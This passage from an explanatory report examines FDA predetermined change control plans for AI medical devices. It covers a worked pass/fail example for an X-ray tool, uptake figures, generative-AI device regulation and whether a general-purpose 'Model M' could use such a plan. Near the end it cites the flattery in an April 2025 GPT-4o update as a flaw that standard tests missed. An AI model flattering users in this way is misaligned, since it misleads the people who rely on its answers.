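The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. According to FDA slides, the assessment should cover the changes together as well as one at a time. For instance, a tool might work well with a new scanner and with older patients, but make mistakes when the new scanner is used on older patients.

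If a company can't fix the faults that officials find in its plan, officials may still authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan. If they authorise both, the company should tell users on the label that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance.

### Changes that a plan cannot cover

A plan can't change a device's intended use. The FDA also considers most changes to a device's indications for use (the conditions and patients it is for) unsuitable for a plan, because officials would struggle to judge in advance whether the device would remain safe and effective. A plan therefore couldn't extend a tool for finding collapsed lungs to finding tumours. A proposed change such as "improve the algorithm" would also be unacceptable, because it is too vague to test. Changes to the plan itself generally need a new submission, which prevents a company from relaxing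 its own pass marks.

If a company wants to make a change outside its plan, the ordinary rules apply, and it needs a new submission only if the change is significant enough. If the change is in the plan but the company departs from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission, because plans contain only changes that would normally require one. Releasing a change without a required submission would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seek to seize it or obtain a court order. A company doesn't break the plan by deciding not to make a planned change.

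### One update that passes and one that fails

Suppose the FDA clears an imaging tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from two makes of scanner. The tool detects 92 of every 100 collapsed lungs (92% sensitivity) and correctly clears 88 of every 100 X-rays without one (88% specificity). The plan allows the company to retrain the tool on images from other makes of scanner.

The company must test each new version on 500 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without. Half of each group comes from the original scanners and half from the new one, and none of the X-rays come from patients in the training data. A tool can do well in a test partly by luck, so the plan sets minimums for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the lowest true value that fits the result. These minimums are 89% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity. On the original scanners, measured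 sensitivity must also stay within two percentage points of the cleared version's 92%.

| Version | Sensitivity (lower end) | Specificity (lower end) | Sensitivity on original scanners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared version | 92.0% (89.6%) | 88.0% (86.0%) | 92.0% | Authorised by the FDA |
| First update | 93.0% (90.8%) | 89.0% (87.1%) | 91.6% | Passes |
| Second update | 94.0% (91.9%) | 84.5% (82.3%) | 92.4% | Fails |

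The company can install the first update without asking the FDA. It must record the results and update the label as the plan requires.

The second update detects more collapsed lungs but fails because it raises too many false alarms. If a hospital X-rayed 10,000 patients, 200 of whom had a collapsed lung, this version would find about two more cases than the first update and produce about 440 more false alarms. The company can leave the first update running while it retrains the tool. But if the company kept testing versions on the same images, one might eventually pass by luck, so a good protocol would limit the number of attempts or require new images.

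If the company believed that finding two more patients was worth the extra false alarms, it would have to argue that in a new submission, because it can't change the pass marks after seeing the results. The fixed limits also stop small losses from adding up over many updates.

The developers of Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, updated it under a similar plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also had to check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular patient groups.

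### How widely companies use the plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, had a plan. More than half of the 28 were radiology devices. Nearly all of the 2024 authorisations came before the FDA finalised its guidance that December, so the proportion may have risen since.

No one appears to have published a count of devices with a plan across all years. The FDA's list contained more than 1,250 AI devices by July 2025, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). The share with a plan is probably lower across the whole list than among the 2024 devices, because many older devices predate the plans.

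The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. But manufacturers can leave out trade secrets, and summaries of AI devices often omit basic information. In the study of 2024 authorisations, only 73 of the 168 summaries, which covered devices with and without plans, reported the patients' sex and only 26 their race or ethnicity. Without the original results for a group, outsiders can't tell whether an update has made a device worse for that group. There appears to be little published research on how detailed the plans are or how often companies use them after authorisation.

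It is also unclear whether any authorised device learns continuously. The guidance allows for devices that update themselves automatically, and the FDA suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go, but the agency does not appear to have publicly confirmed authorising such a device. Fibresolve is "locked", meaning it stays the same until its developers release an update. The plans have therefore shown some promise for updates in batches, but they remain largely untested for continuous learning.

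Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, supports approving devices together with plans for their future changes. It tested the method in a simulation, described in its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, but UK law does not yet formally provide for such plans. An international forum of device regulators has also finalised principles for them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

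### Medical devices built on general-purpose models

The imaging tool has one task, and the company can count its mistakes. But a medical chatbot may receive almost any question and answer it in many ways. The FDA accepts that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, as MedTech Dive reported. The manufacturer may also rely on another company's model, which can change without the manufacturer's involvement.

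On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on these problems in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper doesn't change policy, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the options for handling changes range from a note in the manufacturer's own records to authorisation before each change. Predetermined plans are one option in between.

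The FDA is considering testing these devices somewhat as medical boards test doctors, using a sample of the questions they might face. The tests would check abilities such as recognising an emergency, calculating a dose and refusing requests outside the device's role. The manufacturer could repeat the tests when the device changed.

This suggests a way to plan for changes that nobody can describe in advance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) compares such a plan to writing software to pass a set of tests that the FDA has approved beforehand. The manufacturer wouldn't need to know how the model would change, only what the device must still be able to do. Innolitics also proposed running tests every night to detect whether a cloud company had changed its model without notice. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review,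 so its clients would benefit from this approach, but the argument is good. The main weakness is that a nightly test may detect a harmful change only after patients have used the device. A contract to keep the old version available during testing, like the recruitment company's, would be safer.

Goryachev argues on a personal blog that the plans suit traditional models because "everyone knows what the device will do tomorrow". A supplier can retrain or replace a general-purpose model, and the model's answers may change in ways regulators did not consider when they first cleared the device. This is a strong objection to a plan that only lists changes, but a weaker one to a plan based on repeated tests.

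Repeated tests still need acceptance criteria. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks that plans could help, but notes that the FDA has not discussed how manufacturers should derive these criteria for devices whose answers vary. Lenz also points out that the quality rules require new tests after a design change, whereas a generative device's performance may drift without a distinct change. Regular monitoring could deal with the drift, but it would also need acceptance criteria.

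One solution is to keep the device's job narrow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to evaluate specific tasks under defined conditions and avoid broad claims of "competency". The Chamber represents manufacturers and model developers, but its proposal would make it easier to write a plan with clear limits. Innolitics describes a device called UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol runs underneath. If the manufacturer replaced the language model, it would have far less to retest than the maker of a chatbot that gave its own medical advice.

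The FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this because a pre-launch study examines only one version, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but patients would be exposed to those failures first. Lenz adds that the FDA has raised similar ideas before but been reluctant to act on them. Accepting more uncertainty would also be awkward to combine with a predetermined plan, since the 2022 statute requires the device to be safe and effective before any planned change.

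By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years.

### Could Model M have such a plan?

Unlike a medical chatbot, which at least has a medical purpose, Model M has no single intended use against which to judge whether a change is acceptable. Its developer could still set limits on particular risks, for example by promising that no update would raise the model's score on a test of biological-weapons knowledge above a certain level.

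Such a plan could have covered the further training in the November update, provided that the new version stayed within the limits. It could also have covered the email tool if the developer had already intended in September to add one. The looser biology filter would have been the hardest part to include, because the FDA's plans are for changes meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and loosening a filter may make a model both more useful and more dangerous.

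Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to measure, such as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. If an authorised plan had required only OpenAI's standard tests, that update would have passed, and OpenAI could have pointed to the regulator's approval of its method. A plan for a general-purpose model would therefore need close monitoring and a quick way to restore the previous version.

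The law is also an obstacle, because neither EU nor US federal law generally requires official approval before a company releases or updates a general-purpose model. Manufacturers of medical devices want plans because they would otherwise need a new FDA submission for each significant change, but an advance exemption would benefit Model M's developer very little. Lawmakers would first have to require approval, or use a weaker arrangement in which developers filed their limits with a regulator and reported any update that exceeded them.

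The method is more promising for products built on Model M, such as a tool that summarises X-ray reports. The tool's manufacturer could define the task, set pass marks and list "a new version of Model M" as a planned change, though the FDA might find that description too vague. The manufacturer would also need advance notice of updates. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files on their models, which device manufacturers could cite with permission. These files could include commitments to announce updates. But the agency has acknowledged that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A developer with few medical customers might not submit a file.
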